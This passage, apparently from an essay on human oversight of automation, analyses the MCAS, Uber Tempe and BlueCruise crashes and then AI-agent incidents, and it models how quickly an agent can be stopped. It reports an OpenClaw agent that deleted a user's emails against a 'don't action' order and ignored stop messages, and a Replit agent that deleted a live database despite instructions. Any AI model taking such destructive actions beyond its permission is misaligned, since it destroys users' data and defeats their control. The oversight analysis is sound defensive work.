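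Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, partly because it assumed pilots would respond promptly. The more serious classifications, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required stronger safeguards. In effect, Boeing counted the pilots' override as a safety feature without having tested it under realistic conditions.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Among other things, it asked the agency to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that show crews which action is most urgent. The board relied on preliminary accident reports and did not test crews with and without the extra alerts. Its evidence therefore shows that Boeing's assumption was unsafe, but not how many crews would have coped with simpler alerts.

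Telling pilots what to do was not enough either. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the symptoms and an instruction to leave the motor switched off, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later.

A company that lists "the user can stop the agent" as a safeguard makes the same kind of assumption as Boeing did. To test it, the company would have to include the distractions of a real failure, such as error messages from other programs and two more agents waiting for answers.

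### The lone monitor in Tempe

Unlike the pilots in these accidents, who knew that something was wrong, the single operator in Tempe had to notice danger without help from the machine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 72 km/h while Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
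|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives normally | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down | Has not yet taken over |
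| 0.02 | Returns control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave no alert during that second. In terms of Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule, Uber reduced the machine's false alarms by relying on a person whose miss rate it did not know.

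The alert came too late for the operator to act on it. It sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and the fastest mean takeover time among the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined was 0.69 seconds. The operator's only real chance was to see Herzberg without being alerted. NTSB investigators returned to the site at the same time of night and found that people could see considerably further than the car's forward video suggests, in which Herzberg appears only two seconds before the impact. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

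The operator had spent 34 per cent of the moving part of the trip looking down towards the phone, which was streaming a television programme. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Nothing went wrong that time, and a person monitoring a system learns from such experiences that looking away is safe.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise, for example, still used two (Fortune, 2019). A second person would probably have noticed the operator streaming television, but would not have doubled the chance of noticing Herzberg, since two people can each assume that the other is watching. Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings, and it had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system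 was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Holding the operator responsible for watching television is reasonable, but it does not help a company choose a safer arrangement, because anyone hired as a replacement would have had the same monotonous job. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, began monitoring operators' attention as they drove, and let Volvo's braking system work alongside its own.

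The test drivers in California who took over in 1.14 seconds on average had essentially the same job, but that average counts only completed takeovers, so it leaves out an operator who never looks up.

### Hands-free driving in San Antonio

Many newer cars try to address this problem with a camera that monitors the driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving such cars. Both were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads.

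In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, the Ford was travelling at about 120 km/h when it hit a Honda stopped in a motorway lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered. Moments earlier, an attentive driver ahead of the Ford had avoided the Honda by changing lanes quickly.

The Ford's camera measured how long the driver looked away, but even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. In the first crash, the driver looked repeatedly at the car's central screen and only briefly at the road. In the second, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, was speeding and had probably been using a phone. The NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish someone looking at the road from someone looking at a phone held in front of it. Tesla's steering-wheel reminders, which drivers learned to satisfy with a nudge, had a similar flaw, because both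 carmakers monitored signs of attention that drivers could produce without paying attention.

According to Collision Repair Mag, the NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. This is plausible, but drivers also look at navigation screens in cars without automation, and an investigation of one crash can't determine whether this driver would have looked away less without it. National figures would help, but the NTSB found that manufacturers learn of crashes involving partial automation late and report them inconsistently, so the US data are probably incomplete.

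### An agent that kept deleting email

Nobody has investigated an AI agent's mistake on a personal computer as thoroughly as these crashes. The best-known case comes from the posts of the user herself, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it started deleting emails anyway.

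Yue was away from the computer, a Mac mini, and tried to stop the agent by phone. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show that Yue asked the agent at 6 p.m. what it was doing. One of the agent's commands, labelled a "nuclear option" in a comment, would bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue sent more messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but none of them worked (HackerNoon). In a post reproduced by Krebs on Security (2026), Yue described running to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb." Yue then ended the agent's processes on the computer.

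Yue says the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, including its instructions and everything it has read so far. When a long task fills that space, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the order to wait for approval was lost in this process. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was much larger.

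This mechanism fits the facts, but Yue's account is the only evidence for it, and the reports differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single news article and describes an attempt to delete emails. To confirm the mechanism, someone would need to find a summary in the agent's log that leaves out the instruction.

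If Yue is right, the approval step existed only as a sentence in the model's working text. In Claude Code, the software around the model withholds the command until the user answers an approval prompt. That barrier remains even if the model loses a sentence from its working text, although a user can still click yes without reading the prompt.

The stop messages had a similar weakness. A chat message stops an agent only if the software delivers it in time and the model then follows it. Ending the process does not depend on the model's response. Yue could reliably stop the agent this way, but only from another room.

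Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune. That judgment partly reflects hindsight. Trying an agent on a test inbox for weeks is more careful than what many users do, but this test inbox was too small to trigger the failure, so the weeks of success gave no information about it. The drivers on the Swedish test track made a similar mistake when they assumed that a car that followed traffic well would also brake for an obstacle.

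Some losses happen too fast for any stop button to prevent. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database, despite instructions to change nothing. Deleting a database may take only one command, and the deletion was complete by the time Lemkin found out. The agent told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

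### A takeover buffer for agents

These cases suggest how to extend the takeover buffer to agents. A driver's first input usually begins to move the car at once, but an agent may carry on after its user has ordered it to stop. The stop delay therefore has to come off as well:

agent buffer = time until damage cannot be undone − time to notice, decide and send the order − stop delay

Suppose an agent starts deleting emails permanently, at five per second. Its user takes 20 seconds to notice and send the first stop message. The user spends 15 seconds on messages that have no effect, then takes 40 seconds to reach the computer and end the process. The stop delay is 15 + 40 = 55 seconds, and the agent has been running for 75 seconds in all:

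emails deleted = 5 × (20 + 15 + 40) = 375

The first email disappears after 0.2 seconds, so the buffer for preventing all loss is 0.2 − 20 − 55 = −74.8 seconds. The agent needs 400 seconds to empty an inbox of 2,000 emails, so the buffer for saving at least some of them is 400 − 20 − 55 = 325 seconds. Because the user is far too late to save every email but has ample time to save some, a developer has to specify which loss the stop button is supposed to prevent.

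The developer could improve the result in several ways:

| Arrangement | Running time | Emails deleted | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 75 s | 375 | 375 |
| A remote stop that works within 1 second | 21 s | 105 | 105 |
| A limit of one deletion every 10 seconds | 75 s | 7 | 7 |
| The remote stop and the limit together | 21 s | 2 | 2 |
| An undo function that works for 30 days | 75 s | 375 | 0 |

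A working remote stop prevents 270 deletions, but the agent still deletes 100 emails before the user has sent the order to stop. A faster stop would save at most five more emails. To save more than that, the developer has to slow the agent down or help the user notice the problem sooner.

The rate limit works well in this example partly because the user still notices the deletions after 20 seconds. Slow deletions are less conspicuous, and if the user took ten minutes to notice, the agent would delete 65 emails even with the limit. The limit also slows down legitimate work, since deleting 2,000 unwanted emails would take more than five and a half hours. A developer could instead make the software pause after 20 deletions and ask whether to continue. At five deletions per second, the pause would come after four seconds, before the user had noticed the problem.

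Undo makes the most difference, because it extends the time until damage is permanent from a fraction of a second to 30 days. Yue may have been able to use it, because the agent's command used the word "trash" and went to Gmail, which normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. But undo can't recall an email that someone has already read, and it helps only if the agent cannot also empty the trash.

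A slower remote stop would help less. If a central control took 35 seconds to halt the model's output, the agent would delete 275 emails, 100 before the order and 175 after it. That is fewer than the 375 in the original case, but many more than with a one-second remote stop. Thirty-five seconds might be quick enough for a training run that lasts weeks, but not for a hundred agents that each act five times a second, because they could take 17,500 actions in that time.

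Stopping a model's output also may not stop a command the model has already issued. In the earlier example of the full server, the deletion takes forty seconds and erases the customer records in the sixth second. If the programmer halts the agent's model in the third second but the deletion continues, the records are still lost. A developer should therefore measure the stop delay up to the last change to the user's files, even if the agent's output ends sooner.
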